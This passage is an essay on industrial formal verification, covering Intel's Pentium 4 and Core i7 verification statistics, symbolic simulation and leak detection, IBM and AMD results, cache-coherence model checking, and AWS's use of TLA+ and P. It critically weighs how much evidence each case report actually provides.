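The Pentium 4, launched in November 2000, was Intel's first processor to undergo large-scale formal verification. Engineers filed 7,855 logic bugs before *tape-out*, when a company sends the finished design to the factory for its first samples. Bentley's *Validating the Intel® Pentium® 4 Microprocessor* breaks the total down by method.

| How the team found the bug | Bugs | Share |
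|---|---|---|
| Testing large parts of the chip separately | 3,411 | 43% |
| Testing the whole chip | 2,398 | 31% |
| Reading the code | 1,554 | 20% |
| Formal verification and several minor methods | 492 | 6% |

Formal verification on its own found over 100 bugs, a little more than 1 per cent of the total. The team believed every other check before manufacture would have missed about 20 of these, or one in every 400 bugs on the project. Engineers reading the code found more than ten times as many bugs as formal verification did.

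The tests ran on a simulation of the chip's *register-transfer level* (RTL) code, which describes the circuit clock cycle by clock cycle. The Pentium 4's RTL code was more than a million lines long. On Intel's faster computers of the time, a simulation of the whole chip ran at three to five cycles a second. Several thousand computers ran tests around the clock, and by tape-out they had simulated 2.384 × 10¹¹ cycles. A 1 GHz processor would run that many cycles in about four minutes, though Bentley says two. The finished chip, at 1.4 GHz, would take just under three.

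The formal team could not cover the whole chip either. Schubert reports in *High Level Formal Verification of Next-Generation Microprocessors* that Intel's model checker could handle only pieces of logic with several hundred inputs and stored bits, so engineers split larger properties into many small ones. The team concentrated on the floating-point units and the instruction decoder, which on earlier chips had produced *escapes*, bugs that pass every check before manufacture.

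The 1 per cent figure understates what the formal checks found where engineers applied them, because the 7,855 bugs come from the whole chip. But the 20 hard-to-find bugs came largely from places where Intel already expected trouble, so nobody can extrapolate from them to the rest of the design. A fair comparison would need the number of bugs testing found in the same units, which Bentley does not give.

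Most of these bugs also differ from the lock bug. Intel's checkers examined the RTL code itself, so a clean result applied to the circuit and not only to a short description of the design. The checkers could therefore catch coding errors as well as design bugs. Intel traced 12.7 per cent of the Pentium 4's bugs to careless slips such as typing and copying errors, 11.4 per cent to misunderstandings between engineers, and 9.3 per cent to faults in the definition of the chip's internal organisation, the category closest to a design bug.

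### A single bit in the multiplier

Bentley describes two of the 20 bugs, one of which was in the Pentium 4's floating-point adder. An adder produces an extra digit, called a carry-out, when a sum is too long for it, just as 60 + 50 needs a third digit. For one combination of inputs, this adder signalled a carry-out when there was none.

The other bug affected rounding in the multiplier. The exact product of two long binary numbers has about twice as many bits as either, so the multiplier keeps the leading bits and drops the rest. In a mode called "round up", it must raise the result by one unit in the last place if any dropped bit is a 1. A *sticky bit* records whether there is one. The circuit could set the sticky bit wrongly when the two inputs had the form

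(*X* × 2¹⁵ + 1) × 2^*i* and (*Y* × 2¹⁵ + 1) × 2^*j*, with *i* + *j* = 54,

where *X* and *Y* are any whole numbers that fit. Multiplying these out gives

(*XY* × 2³⁰ + (*X* + *Y*) × 2¹⁵ + 1) × 2⁵⁴.

The lowest 1 in this product has 54 zeros below it and 14 zeros directly above it, so it can be the only 1 among the dropped bits. For example, the square of 1 + 2⁻⁴⁰ is 1 + 2⁻³⁹ + 2⁻⁸⁰. The last term is too small to keep, but in round-up mode it should still raise the result by one unit. If the sticky bit is wrongly 0, the result is not rounded up.

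Bentley estimates that random inputs would trigger this bug about once in 5 × 10²⁰ multiplications. At a billion multiplications a second, that would take roughly 16,000 years. Even if Intel had run a random multiplication in every cycle it simulated before tape-out, the chance of hitting the bug would have been about one in two billion. Random tests on finished chips were enough to expose the 1994 division bug, which affected one random division in 9 billion, but they would not have helped much with this one.

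These figures rule out random tests as a way to find the bug, but not tests designed to check rounding. An engineer checking whether a multiplier handles a tiny remainder correctly would naturally try a number like 1 + 2⁻⁴⁰. Kahan's tester for dividers similarly used numbers near the boundaries of the lookup table. The team's judgement that nothing else would have caught the bug applies only to the tests that Intel planned to run.

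Bentley also writes that either bug could have led to a recall like the one in 1994. This is less convincing for the multiplier bug, which would have changed only the last bit of a result, in a rounding mode that ordinary programs seldom use. A false carry-out could do more damage, but he doesn't estimate how often it would have occurred.

Schubert, also at Intel, counts 18 critical bugs found before the first chips were made, and says experts on the project judged that tests would probably have missed some of the bugs the formal team found. The 18 include arithmetic bugs and several in control logic. In one, a cache of decoded instructions dropped valid data, which could leave the processor waiting forever. Schubert also describes a deadlock that took 21 clock cycles to develop and involved circuits by several designers. He considers it nearly impossible for the designers, who each worked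 mainly on one area, to have thought through every possibility that many cycles deep. Nobody has published a probability for these control bugs, so the claim that tests would have missed them rests on the experts' opinion.

Better tests could also reach parts of the design that Intel's first tests had missed. The team had written more than 12,000 new tests to explore the instruction set, and was surprised to find that they exercised less than 10 per cent of the paths through the microcode, the built-in programs that carry out complex instructions. The test writers had set up memory to avoid slow operations because the simulator was already slow. When they changed the tests to include these operations, they found several more bugs.

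### Simulating with letters instead of numbers

For its Core i7 processor, Intel went further and made formal verification the main check on the execution engine, a large part of the chip. *Replacing Testing with Formal Verification in Intel Core i7 Processor Execution Engine*, by Kaivola, Ghughal and colleagues, describes the project, which relied mostly on symbolic simulation. Bryant had used a form of this technique to build decision diagrams for his division circuit.

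Bar Kama and Kaivola (2021), in *Hardware Security Leak Detection by Symbolic Simulation*, illustrate the technique with a circuit that has three inputs, *a*, *b* and *c*, and three gates. The first gate inverts *c*. The second outputs 1 if *b* and the inverted *c* are both 1. The third outputs 1 if *a* or the second gate's output is 1. An ordinary simulator needs eight runs to cover every input. A symbolic simulator needs one run, in which the inputs are the letters themselves, and its output is the expression

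*a* OR (*b* AND NOT *c*).

If the designer had forgotten the inverter, the output would be *a* OR (*b* AND *c*). A program that compares this with the required expression would find that they differ exactly when *a* is 0 and *b* is 1, whatever *c* is. This gives the engineer the complete condition for failure, whereas an ordinary test gives at most one failing case.

The simulator also has a value X, which means "unknown". An AND gate with inputs 0 and X outputs 0, but with inputs 1 and X it outputs X. In the three-gate circuit, setting *a* to 1 makes the output 1 even when *b* and *c* are X. Engineers put X on every signal that shouldn't matter, which keeps the expressions small. If the property still holds, it holds for every value of those signals. If an X reaches the output, the check is inconclusive and the engineer has to supply more detail.

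In a larger example from Bar Kama and Kaivola, a 16-bit arithmetic unit combines two numbers with OR. The engineer fixes the control signals that select this operation, puts letters on the 32 input bits during the cycle when the operation starts, and leaves those signals at X in every other cycle. Two cycles later, the outputs are expressions in those letters. This single run covers more than 4 billion pairs of inputs, whatever the unit does before or afterwards. For some operations, such as division, the expressions would grow too large, so the engineers split the calculation into steps and check each one, as Bryant did.

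A run of this kind begins in a completely unknown state and follows one operation for a fixed number of cycles, whereas TLC searches outward from a starting state. The unknown state includes combinations that the real circuit can never reach, and some of them would make the operation fail. Suppose two control flags each connect a different source to the same wires, and the rest of the logic never turns both on at once. A run that leaves both flags unknown will report a false alarm.

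To rule out such alarms, an engineer proposes an invariant, here that the two flags are never both on. The program checks that the invariant holds after the circuit starts up and that every clock cycle preserves it. The check of the operation can then assume it. In simplified form, Kaivola and colleagues prove for each operation that

*start* AND *surroundings* AND *internal* ⇒ *result* = *required result*,

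where *start* says that the operation has begun, *surroundings* restricts the signals arriving from other parts of the chip, and *internal* contains the restrictions that follow from the invariants.

The Core i7's invariant had about 800 parts because the chip saves power by stopping the clocks of idle circuits, which then keep their old values. Many conditions that would hold automatically with all the clocks running therefore needed their own proof. A person had to find these conditions, a task the engineers call "something of a black art". The assumptions about the surroundings could also be wrong, so the team turned each into an automatic check that ran during tests of the whole chip. These checks led to many corrections.

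### Five bugs that the proofs missed

The Core i7 project covered the execution cluster, which carries out the calculations for more than 2,700 *microinstructions*, the small operations that the processor breaks instructions into. Five to eight people worked on the project at any time, for a total of about twenty person-years. The team was comparable in size to a normal testing team for a cluster, or slightly larger.

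The team dropped *coverage-driven testing*, in which engineers list every interesting situation they can think of and run random tests until they have covered most of the list. They still used simulation extensively for early checks of basic functions, ran a moderate number of stress tests, and used tests in place of proofs that were late. Other engineers continued to test the whole chip.

Three bugs in the execution cluster reached the first silicon, and Intel had to fix them before production. Kaivola and colleagues say this was the lowest number for any cluster. Tests of the whole chip caught two more bugs that the proofs had missed.

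| Bug | Found in | Why the proofs missed it |
|---|---|---|
| Storing certain data as a floating-point number signalled an event wrongly for negative infinity | Silicon | The property left this signal unspecified |
| When two threads sent out a mode setting at the same moment, both received the same one | Silicon | The team had not yet checked this logic |
| Certain memory accesses produced the wrong type of fault | Silicon | The circuit followed its protocol with the memory cluster, but the protocol was wrong |
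| A flag for inexact results came on for some exact results that were very small | Whole-chip tests | The code and the property both came from an earlier project and lacked an intended change |
| Reading certain stored constants corrupted the flags of the next comparison | Whole-chip tests | The team had not yet checked the control logic |

Three of the five misses came from wrong properties, which Intel's engineers call specifications, and two came from unfinished work. The wrong fault type was a design bug in the same sense as the lock bug, because the circuit did what its design required. But for the inexact-result flag, the code and the property contained the same mistake, so comparing them could not expose it. The whole-chip tests could expose it because they compared the chip with a separate simulator of the instruction set.

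Kaivola and colleagues take comfort that none of the missed bugs got through because of a failure in the method itself. This is a narrow claim, since anyone who uses the method has to write the properties and finish the proofs in time. They think automatically comparing their properties with the testers' reference would probably have caught at least two of the three mistakes.

The low number of escapes is encouraging, but it doesn't come from a controlled comparison. Kaivola and colleagues don't give the numbers for the other clusters, and those clusters do different work. Bentley reports, for instance, that the memory cluster was the largest source of hardware bugs on both the Pentium Pro and the Pentium 4, with about a quarter of the total. The execution cluster might have had few escapes with ordinary testing too. Intel had also verified much of its arithmetic on earlier chips, so the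 team could reuse proofs and experience. Still, the project shows that a product team can rely mainly on proofs for a large component, at about the usual cost, without an obvious loss of quality.

### Why extra checks look like poor value

Kaivola and colleagues argue that adding formal verification to a full testing programme will nearly always look like a poor investment. Careful testing finds most of the bugs and gets most of the credit. The rest lie in extreme corners of the design, which formal checks reach only with thorough and costly effort. A small effort finds nothing new, and even a large one finds only a few bugs. Managers therefore pay for formal checks only where a missed bug would be so visible and expensive that almost any effort seems worthwhile.

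The Pentium 4 followed this pattern. Schubert writes that testing was meant to catch most of the bugs quickly, and formal verification was then meant to make sure that no corner cases remained. The number of bugs the formal team found therefore depended partly on how many the testers had left, so it is weak evidence of how many the formal checks would have found if they had come first.

Kaivola and colleagues explain why a company usually can't recover the cost of a proof by doing less testing either. Testers cannot list every situation that matters, so they rely on random tests to exercise many unlisted situations on the way to the listed ones. If they drop the tests for a feature because someone has proved it correct, they also lose whatever else those tests would have exercised by accident. They therefore still need nearly all the tests.

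The saving comes when proofs replace most of the testing for a whole component, as on the Core i7. For this to work, the proofs must cover everything the tests would have covered and keep up with a design that changes constantly. Engineers often complain that formal verification is late. Kaivola and colleagues attribute this partly to teams having to solve a research problem before they can check anything, and partly to a lack of material from earlier projects.

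Proofs take less time when engineers can reuse earlier work. Schubert's example is a property of the memory unit, that certain registers are cleared of instructions the processor should no longer execute. The first proof took about 12 person-quarters, or three years of one person's time. With a newer tool, engineers needed 5 person-quarters to prove it for a revised version of the chip, and 1.5 for the next version. Engineers can also find bugs by reusing proofs. Bentley reports that when Intel reran its proofs on the first chip derived from the Pentium 4, one failed and revealed a complex floating-point bug.

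The argument about poor returns explains why a low count doesn't necessarily mean the method is weak, but it isn't evidence that the method is strong. The count would also be low if the testers had missed nothing. Escapes, the bugs that remain after all the checks, are a better measure. Schubert reported in 2003 that nobody had yet found a design error in the parts of the Pentium 4 that Intel had formally verified. The Core i7 had three escapes, a worse result but a more informative one, because its engineers relied much less on tests. Both figures come from the people who ran the programmes.

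Whether the 20 bugs on the Pentium 4 justified the cost of finding them depends on what they would have done in customers' computers. A recall as large as the one in 1994 would pay for a great many person-years of work, but nobody knows whether any of the 20 would have caused one. Kaivola and colleagues conclude that, where engineers have the experience and the reusable proofs, the choice depends mainly on how much risk a company will tolerate.

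### Hundreds of bugs at IBM and two at AMD

IBM gives a larger number than Intel, but with less detail. Paruthi's *Large-scale Application of Formal Verification* reports that formal tools found "hundreds of bugs" in POWER7, a high-end eight-core processor. It says that many of them would have been extremely difficult to find by traditional methods, but doesn't give a count of those or of all the bugs on the project.

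IBM's engineers chose the blocks for the most thorough checks because they were complex, were hard to test in other ways, or had produced late bugs on earlier projects. As at Intel, the results therefore come from the places where the method could help most. IBM's designers also used the tools to check their own code before passing it to the testers, which saves time because a designer can fix an error without waiting for a simulation to fail. But some of the bugs found this way must have been ones that ordinary tests would soon have exposed, so IBM's hundreds of bugs are not comparable with Intel's 20.

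IBM also used formal tools to investigate failures in finished chips. Such failures typically require many events to coincide, since tests would otherwise have exposed them before manufacture. An engineer simulating a large part of the chip to reproduce one cannot directly control the signals that enter the faulty block. A formal tool can explore that block alone, with every permitted combination of inputs. Paruthi reports that once IBM's engineers knew roughly where the fault lay, the tools helped them find its cause quickly and prove that the repair worked.

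These cases show that formal tools can find bugs that testing missed, although the engineers knew there was a bug to find. *Every Cloud*, a conference paper, describes a similar failure in another team's memory controller, which the team had tested extensively with random inputs and coverage goals. A sequence of writes to particular combinations of memory banks and rows still broke the timing rules, and nobody noticed until the chip was in the laboratory. The paper gives this bug as the reason the team began to explore formal verification.

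Russinoff (1998), in *A Mechanically Checked Proof of IEEE Compliance of the Floating Point Multiplication*, used the theorem prover ACL2 to check multiplication, division and square root in AMD's K7 processor. He worked from a description of the hardware derived from a C program that AMD had used for preliminary testing. His first attempts at a proof revealed two design flaws that some 80 million test cases had missed.

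The proof also covered rounding, which Bryant, Clarke and Zhao had left out. The standard for computer arithmetic requires each operation to behave as if it first computed the exact answer and then rounded it. For multiplication, this means the result must equal the rounded value of *a* × *b*. ACL2 works with fractions and cannot represent an irrational square root directly, so Russinoff used bounds. If *l* and *h* are fractions with *l*² ≤ *b* ≤ *h*², then the computed root of *b* must lie between the rounded values of *l* and *h*.

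If the 80 million tests were random, they would have had less than a 1 per cent chance of exposing the Pentium's division bug. AMD would also have run more tests before it sold the chip, which might have caught the two flaws. The proof took a good deal of human work, with about 250 definitions and 3,000 intermediate results for the prover to check. It also showed that the multiplier could be 75 bits wide instead of 76.

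### When messages overtake one another

The arithmetic bugs depend on rare numbers, whereas bugs in cache-coherence protocols, like the lock bug, depend on rare orders of events. The messages of such a protocol must stop one processor from using an old copy of data after another processor has changed the data. A simple protocol can go wrong as follows.

1. Processor B asks to read a value. The memory controller sends a copy, but the message is slow.
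2. Processor A asks to write the same value, so the controller tells B to discard its copy.
3. This second message overtakes the first. B has nothing to discard yet and confirms that it is done.
4. A writes the new value.
5. The old copy reaches B, which keeps using it.

Real protocols have extra rules to prevent this, but each new rule adds messages, intermediate states and possible orders of events. McMillan writes in *Parameterized Verification of the FLASH Cache Coherence Protocol by Compositional Model Checking* that coherence protocols were perhaps the earliest commercial application of model checking. His proof, for a research machine at Stanford, covered any number of processors, whereas searching a small instance leaves open whether larger ones have errors.

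Model checkers found errors even in protocols that standards bodies had adopted for use by many manufacturers. In *Verification of the Futurebus+ Cache Coherence Protocol*, Clarke, Grumberg and colleagues (1993) found bugs in an IEEE standard for connecting processors and memory. In *Automatic Verification of the SCI Cache Coherence Protocol*, Stern and Dill found several errors in another such standard before they had finished checking it. Many engineers had presumably read both standards closely, so these results support the claim that reviews miss such bugs. However, neither standard was a finished product that had passed a manufacturer's tests.

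Work on the Alpha processors brought the method into a company's product development. *TLA Verification of Cache Coherence Protocols*, a report from Compaq, which then made the Alpha, says that researchers first tried to verify the protocol of a computer built around the EV6 processor. The protocol was too complex to verify completely, but while writing a proof by hand they found the bug that needed four processors and more than 15 messages. The results encouraged Compaq to have engineers and researchers check the protocol of the next processor, the EV7, together. *Checking Cache-Coherence Protocols with TLA+*, by Joshi, Lamport and colleagues, describes their experience using TLC on these protocols.

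Some of the Alpha engineers later took TLA+ to Intel. They had learned that coherence protocols suit formal methods especially well, because most of the bugs show up in a short, abstract description, as *TLA+ Use at Intel* explains. Engineers can write such a description before any RTL code exists, when the design is still easy to change.

*Industrial Use of TLA+*, a page on Lamport's website, quotes results from this early checking at Intel. The formal team filed 45 issues that needed special attention, while a design lead said the team had found "hundreds of bugs". Both figures could be right, since engineers may have fixed most problems without filing them, but only the figure of 45 comes from a record. The design lead also said the unit had the lowest ratio of bugs to lines of RTL code, even though it was new. No bug in the coherence protocol itself appeared later in the RTL code or in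 silicon.

One bug reached silicon in the areas the team had checked. The engineers had accepted an unfounded claim that a piece of logic would never interact with certain protocols, so the specification left out the events that caused the bug, and no search could have found it. Like the wrong properties on the Core i7, this was an error in what people specified.

A careful reader can sometimes find coherence bugs without a checker. The Alpha researchers published a version of the EV6 computer's protocol, with a bug inserted on purpose, as *The Wildfire Verification Challenge Problem*. In August 2000 Georges Gonthier, a computer scientist, reported that he had found the bug without mechanical help. He had also found a simpler one that the researchers had introduced by accident. Gonthier knew there was a bug to find and had a precise specification to read, while reviewers of an ordinary design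 document have neither advantage. His success suggests that some of the benefit of model checking comes from writing the specification, before anyone runs the checker.

### Leaks in circuits with correct results

Intel has routinely used formal verification on its processors' arithmetic since the Pentium 4. By 2016 it was applying the method to the calculating parts of virtually all its processor and graphics designs. O'Leary lists similar methods at IBM, AMD and the smaller chip maker Centaur. According to Bar Kama and Kaivola, a typical Intel execution cluster in 2021 carried out more than 5,000 micro-operations, compared with 2,700 on the Core i7.

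Yet Bar Kama and Kaivola found bugs in a cluster of this kind when they checked a new property, that the result of an operation may depend only on that operation's inputs. Intel had started looking more closely for leaks inside its chips after researchers disclosed Spectre and Meltdown, two ways to extract secret data from processors. Proofs of correct results had not always covered the new property, because designers leave some outputs undefined in cases where no program should use them, and the existing properties allowed any value there. In some of those cases, the circuit put out data that an earlier operation had left behind.

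Symbolic simulation makes such a leak easy to see, because every value has a name. Suppose an operation has inputs *a* and *b*, and *s* is a value left over from an earlier operation. If *s* appears in the expression for the result, the operation can reveal it. By adding a small set of extra checks to its existing proofs, the team showed that large classes of operations had no leaks and found several previously unknown leaks in others. Bar Kama and Kaivola describe these leaks as local and potential, because whether an attacker could exploit one depends on the rest of the processor.

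Arithmetic is also unusually well suited to formal methods, because engineers can state the right answer precisely for every input. O'Leary says designers specify most other functions in English text, tables and diagrams. Engineers also have to describe each block's surroundings accurately enough for a proof, and he says this work limits how widely they use formal methods.

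## Amazon's case reports on TLA+ and P

Engineers who model cloud storage have to describe a far less orderly environment than the inside of a chip. Networks lose messages, disks fail, and operators replace machines while customers' requests keep arriving. The best-known account of model checking under these conditions is the 2014 paper by Newcombe and colleagues, six engineers at AWS. The journal version, *How Amazon Web Services Uses Formal Methods* (2015), goes further and claims that formal methods find design bugs that the engineers know of no other way to find.

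Chris Newcombe began the effort because systems he had designed and reviewed still had bugs, even though Amazon considered the systems successful. They watched for symptoms of bugs while running and tried to recover, but recovery can't bring back data that a bug has destroyed. He at first ignored formal methods, which had a reputation for requiring huge effort to check tiny programs. He changed his mind after reading how the researcher Pamela Zave had used Alloy to find serious bugs in Chord, a respected distributed system from MIT. Newcombe tried Alloy but found no practical way to describe nested data in it. He then came across TLA+ in the appendix of a paper by Lamport. The specifications for the Alpha processors persuaded him that TLA+ could handle intricate protocols. These specifications left out failures, but other papers showed him how to include them.

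### Thirty-five steps to lost data

Amazon launched DynamoDB, a database service, in January 2012. It keeps copies of customers' data in several data centres and offers strong consistency, meaning that a read returns the result of the latest completed write. Tim Rath designed the mechanisms that copy the data and handle failures.

Rath tested the production code on a simulated network that could lose, duplicate and reorder messages. The system also ran for long periods on real hardware under many workloads. To check the design as well as the code, he wrote detailed informal proofs, through which he found several bugs in early versions. He then spent a couple of weeks learning TLA+ and writing a specification.

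Rath ran TLC on ten rented machines with eight cores and 23 gigabytes of memory each. A small, complicated part of the algorithm passed. When he checked the wider fault-tolerant algorithm, TLC found that the system could lose data if a certain sequence of failures and recoveries fell between other operations. The shortest trace showing the bug had 35 high-level steps. Design reviews, code reviews and tests had all missed the bug. TLC later found two more serious bugs in other algorithms, and he fixed all three and checked the results.

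A random test can easily miss such a trace. If the system had only two possible next steps at each point, and only one sequence of 35 steps led to the loss, a random run would follow that sequence about once in 2³⁵ attempts, or 34 billion. Nobody knows the real odds, because a running system usually has more than two possible next steps and several sequences may end in the same loss. TLC doesn't depend on these odds, but its breadth-first search must first cover every state nearer the start, which helps explain the ten machines.

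A reader commenting on *Challenges in Designing at Scale*, a post by James Hamilton of AWS on the blog Perspectives, asked whether such bugs were hard to fix. Rath replied that TLC's traces made the bugs easy to understand and that his fixes had been very easy. He did not think he would have found the bugs without the tool, however much he thought about them. He added that they could have stayed hidden for years, but that as a system grows, an event that would take years to show up today can appear within months or days.

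Rath believes that the specifications were more reliable than his informal proofs and took less time, and says he would have used TLA+ from the start if he had known about it. His opinion carries some weight because he had already tried the alternatives on the same design. But TLC came last, as formal verification did on the Pentium 4, so the case shows what TLC added to the other checks but not how many of the earlier bugs it would also have found. After the launch, Rath reused the specification for a new feature that moves data between data centres, and TLC found a subtle bug in his first design for it.

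### Failures as ordinary steps

Newcombe and colleagues write that TLA+ led them to ask "what needs to go right?" about a design instead of "what might go wrong?" To answer that, an engineer has to write down everything the system relies on in its environment. For example, a communication channel delivers messages if it has not failed, and a process keeps its data if it has not restarted. The specification also has to include the events that can remove these guarantees, such as the channel failing or the process restarting.

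A service much simpler than DynamoDB shows how this works. It keeps a value on three servers, A, B and C. A write counts as committed once two servers have stored it on disk and acknowledged it. A read queries any two servers and returns the newer value. Any two pairs of servers share at least one server, so a read should never miss a committed write. The engineer writes failures, repairs and operators' actions as steps, in the same form as the service's own steps.

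| Step | When it can happen | What it changes |
|---|---|---|
| Message loss | A message is in transit | The message disappears |
| Crash | The server is running | The server stops and loses its memory, but not its disk |
| Restart | The server has crashed | The server reads its disk and runs again |
| Disk failure | At any time | The server stops for good and its data is gone |
| Replacement by an operator | The server's disk has failed | A new server with an empty disk takes its place |

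If servers only crash and restart, the property holds because their disks keep the data. With disk failures and replacements, it fails in five steps: A stores the new value, B stores it, A's disk fails, an operator replaces A with an empty server, and a read queries C and the new A. Neither has the new value, although B still has an intact copy. The operator did nothing wrong, and a test that only crashes and restarts servers would not reveal the problem.

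The design still fails, though by a longer trace, even if a replacement server must copy the newest value from the other two before it answers any reads. A stores the new value and acknowledges it, A's disk fails, and the operator replaces A. The replacement copies the old value, because B and C have nothing newer. Then B stores the new value and acknowledges it. The client now has two acknowledgements and treats the write as committed, but one of them came from the server that was replaced, so a read from the new A and C returns the old value. The design also has to track which servers belong to the group and ignore acknowledgements from former members.

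An engineer who left replacement by an operator out of the specification would get a clean result for the faulty design.

### Ten bugs in six components

After Rath's success, the group presented TLA+ to other engineers at Amazon as "exhaustively testable pseudo-code". At first they avoided the words "formal", "verification" and "proof", because of the widespread view that formal methods are impractical. By the time of the 2014 paper, seven teams were using TLA+ and Amazon had applied it to ten large systems. Newcombe and colleagues give results for six components. Engineers specified some in TLA+ and others in PlusCal, a notation that is closer to a programming language and that a tool translates into TLA+. The table includes EBS, which provides virtual disks for the computers that customers rent.

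| System | Component | Length in lines, without comments | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| S3 | Low-level network algorithm that tolerates faults | 804 (PlusCal) | 2 bugs, plus others in proposed optimisations |
| S3 | Redistribution of data in the background | 645 (PlusCal) | 1 bug, plus another in the first proposed repair |
| DynamoDB | Replication and group membership | 939 (TLA+) | 3 bugs, with shortest traces of up to 35 steps |
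| EBS | Management of volumes | 102 (PlusCal) | 3 bugs |
| Distributed lock manager (internal) | Data structure shared without locks | 223 (PlusCal) | More confidence in the design; missed a liveness bug because the engineers did not check liveness |
| Internal distributed lock manager | Fault-tolerant replication and reconfiguration algorithm | 318 (TLA+) | Found 1 bug; verified an aggressive optimisation |

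Excluding the optimisations and the failed repair, that is ten bugs in about 3,000 lines of specification. The specifications were short enough for one person to write in a few weeks. Fan Zhang, for example, wrote two versions of a specification for S3's network algorithm over a couple of weeks. Before that, the algorithm's documentation consisted of many large state diagrams, and the team had been considering a special Java program to try every possible execution. TLC found two subtle bugs, and Zhang used it to check repairs for both.

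TLC missed the liveness bug because the engineers hadn't set it to check for one. A system that does nothing satisfies every safety property, so checking safety alone can't show that work ever gets done. In a lock-free data structure shared by several threads, for example, a thread might have to retry its operation forever because other threads keep changing the data first, even if no single state is wrong. Newcombe and colleagues don't describe the actual bug or how it was found. Several of the bugs that the Core i7 proofs missed also got through because of what the engineers had set the tool to check.

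### A known bug and a bug found twice

Bogdan Munteanu wrote his first specification for an algorithm with a known bug. Several design and code reviews had missed it, and it had surfaced only after months of testing. Munteanu spent two weeks learning TLA+ and writing the specification, and TLC then found the bug in a few seconds. His team had already designed and reviewed a fix, but when he added it to the specification, TLC showed that the same problem could still occur through a different trace. The team proposed a stronger fix, which passed.

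Comparing seconds with months overstates TLC's advantage, because it leaves out the two weeks of preparation and Munteanu already knew that a bug existed. Someone who knows how an algorithm fails can make sure that the specification includes the relevant events. The failed repair is better evidence of TLC's value, because reviewers had accepted it and TLC showed that they were wrong. The episode matches the result for S3's redistribution of data. If it is the same case, testing had already found one of the ten bugs in the table.

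Michael Deardeuff used TLA+ to find a critical bug in one of AWS's most important new algorithms. Newcombe independently specified the same algorithm in quite a different style, and TLC found the same bug. The AWS engineers take this as a sign that the benefits of TLA+ vary little from one engineer to another. The evidence is limited to one algorithm and two users, one of whom had introduced TLA+ to Amazon. Still, the two engineers chose separately which details to leave out of their specifications, and both kept enough to expose the bug. Other bugs that depend on details they both omitted could have gone undetected.

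### Claims wider than the cases

The journal article's claim that no other known technique can find these bugs is too strong. Testing did find Munteanu's bug, though late, and Rath's informal proofs found several design bugs in DynamoDB. The cases support the narrower claim that TLC found serious design bugs that had survived AWS's reviews and tests.

Newcombe and colleagues brought TLA+ to Amazon and are reporting on their own projects. Nobody assigned similar projects to different methods. Engineers turned to TLA+ when they had a hard problem, so their designs probably had more subtle bugs than most. Newcombe and colleagues write that TLA+ added significant value on all ten systems, but they count confidence in an optimisation as value, so a specification that exposed no bugs could still be a success. Munteanu's second specification, for instance, exposed no bugs but cleared up several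 ambiguities in the documentation. Newcombe and colleagues don't report how many other specifications produced nothing useful or how many engineers gave up.

About ten years of practice produced many more specifications than published results. Drăgoi and Schwiderski-Grosche (2023), in *TLA+ at AWS*, report that a search of the company's code found more than 100 specifications. In the usual pattern they describe, an engineer has a hard problem, learns TLA+ in less than a week, writes a specification, fixes the protocol and moves on. They call this use sporadic and ad hoc, whereas the 2015 article said that Amazon routinely applied formal methods to complex software. In their slides, they also mention possible "survival bias" in the evidence that engineers learn TLA+ quickly. Engineers who give up early may leave no specification to find.

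The bugs are still real, because engineers can verify a counterexample without a control group. If a trace starts in a permitted state, follows the rules at every step and ends in data loss, the specified design can lose data, regardless of who wrote the specification or how the project came about. Engineers can follow the trace by hand and decide whether the real system allows each step. A controlled comparison would instead show how often specifications are worth the effort, and whether the same weeks of extra testing would have found as much.

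Outsiders can't follow these traces, however, because Newcombe and colleagues printed no specifications and describe the 35 steps only in general terms. They left the specifications out because they thought the unfamiliar syntax might put off new users. They reported the missed liveness bug, which makes it less likely that they hid other failures, but the table covers only some of their systems.

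### Fewer locks and fewer messages

AWS engineers also use specifications to make systems faster. A lock or a strict message order slows a system down but rules out many interleavings. Removing it allows those interleavings again, which is a serious risk in a service that holds customers' data. An engineer can first make the change in the specification and have TLC check the additional traces. Newcombe and colleagues report that they removed or narrowed locks and relaxed message orders in ways they would not otherwise have dared.

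Zhang tried out several new features and optimisations for S3's network algorithm, and TLC quickly showed that some would have introduced bugs. Both specifications of Deardeuff's algorithm later helped confirm that a crucial optimisation was safe. Newcombe specified a replication system that a colleague had designed, and came to understand it well enough to propose a change that greatly reduced write latency.

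Brooker and Desai (2025) report in *Systems Correctness Practices at Amazon Web Services* that engineers found a way to reduce a distributed commit in Aurora, Amazon's relational database, from 2 to 1.5 network round trips. They found it by specifying one of Aurora's main commit protocols in TLA+ and in P, a newer language. A distributed commit makes a transaction take effect either on all the machines involved or on none. In the textbook method, a coordinator asks each machine whether it can go ahead and waits for the answers, then sends out the decision and waits for confirmation, which makes two round trips. Half a round trip is a message in one direction, so the engineers eliminated one message delay out of four. Brooker and Desai don't explain how the new protocol works or give measured times, so it isn't clear how much of this gain customers notice.

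AWS also reports finding optimisations for RSA, a widely used encryption scheme, that could increase throughput on its Graviton 2 processor by up to 94 per cent. Engineers used a theorem prover, HOL Light, to show that the faster code was still correct.

### State machines instead of formulas

In 2014 the AWS group reported that engineers from entry level upwards had learned TLA+ and got useful results within two or three weeks. When AWS tried to spread formal methods beyond the first teams, many engineers struggled to become productive with it. Brooker and Desai think the main difficulty is that TLA+ resembles mathematics more than the programming languages that most developers know. A crash of server *s*, for example, might look like this in TLA+:

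`running[s] ∧ running' = [running EXCEPT ![s] = FALSE] ∧ disk' = disk`

The apostrophe marks a value after the step. The formula is a statement about two successive states, not an instruction to stop the server. Server *s* is running in the first state but not in the second, and the other servers and the disks are unchanged. In an ordinary program, a variable keeps its value unless the code changes it, but in TLA+ the engineer has to state that it stays the same, as in the last part of the formula.

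In P, an engineer describes a system as a set of state machines that send each other messages. A server might have a state called "waiting for acknowledgements", with a few lines of program-like code for each kind of message that can arrive in that state. Most of Amazon's developers find this approach familiar because they build services that communicate in much the same way. Microsoft engineers first used P for the USB 3.0 drivers of Windows 8, and AWS has developed it since 2019. Brooker and Desai list S3, EBS, DynamoDB, Aurora and several other AWS products whose teams have used it.

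The P project's *Announcing the New Verification Backend for P* explains that the engineer also writes a test driver, which sets up one configuration of the system. The checker then searches that configuration for a trace that violates a property. P is easier for many engineers to write, but as with TLC, a result for three servers doesn't cover four. Version 3.0 of P added a separate tool for proving that a system behaves correctly in all possible scenarios.

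Reports of bugs found with P are less detailed than the 2014 table. p-org's *Case Studies* describes work on the protocol that sends software updates to small connected devices running FreeRTOS, an operating system from AWS. The team found three bugs in its specification that pointed to "potential issues" in the actual software, but the page doesn't say whether these were real. p-org's *Formal Modeling and Analysis of Distributed Systems* claims that developers can eliminate a large fraction of bugs just by writing the specification, but gives no figures. If the claim is right, the number of bugs a checker reports understates the benefit of specifying a design.

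### A cache that must not return old data

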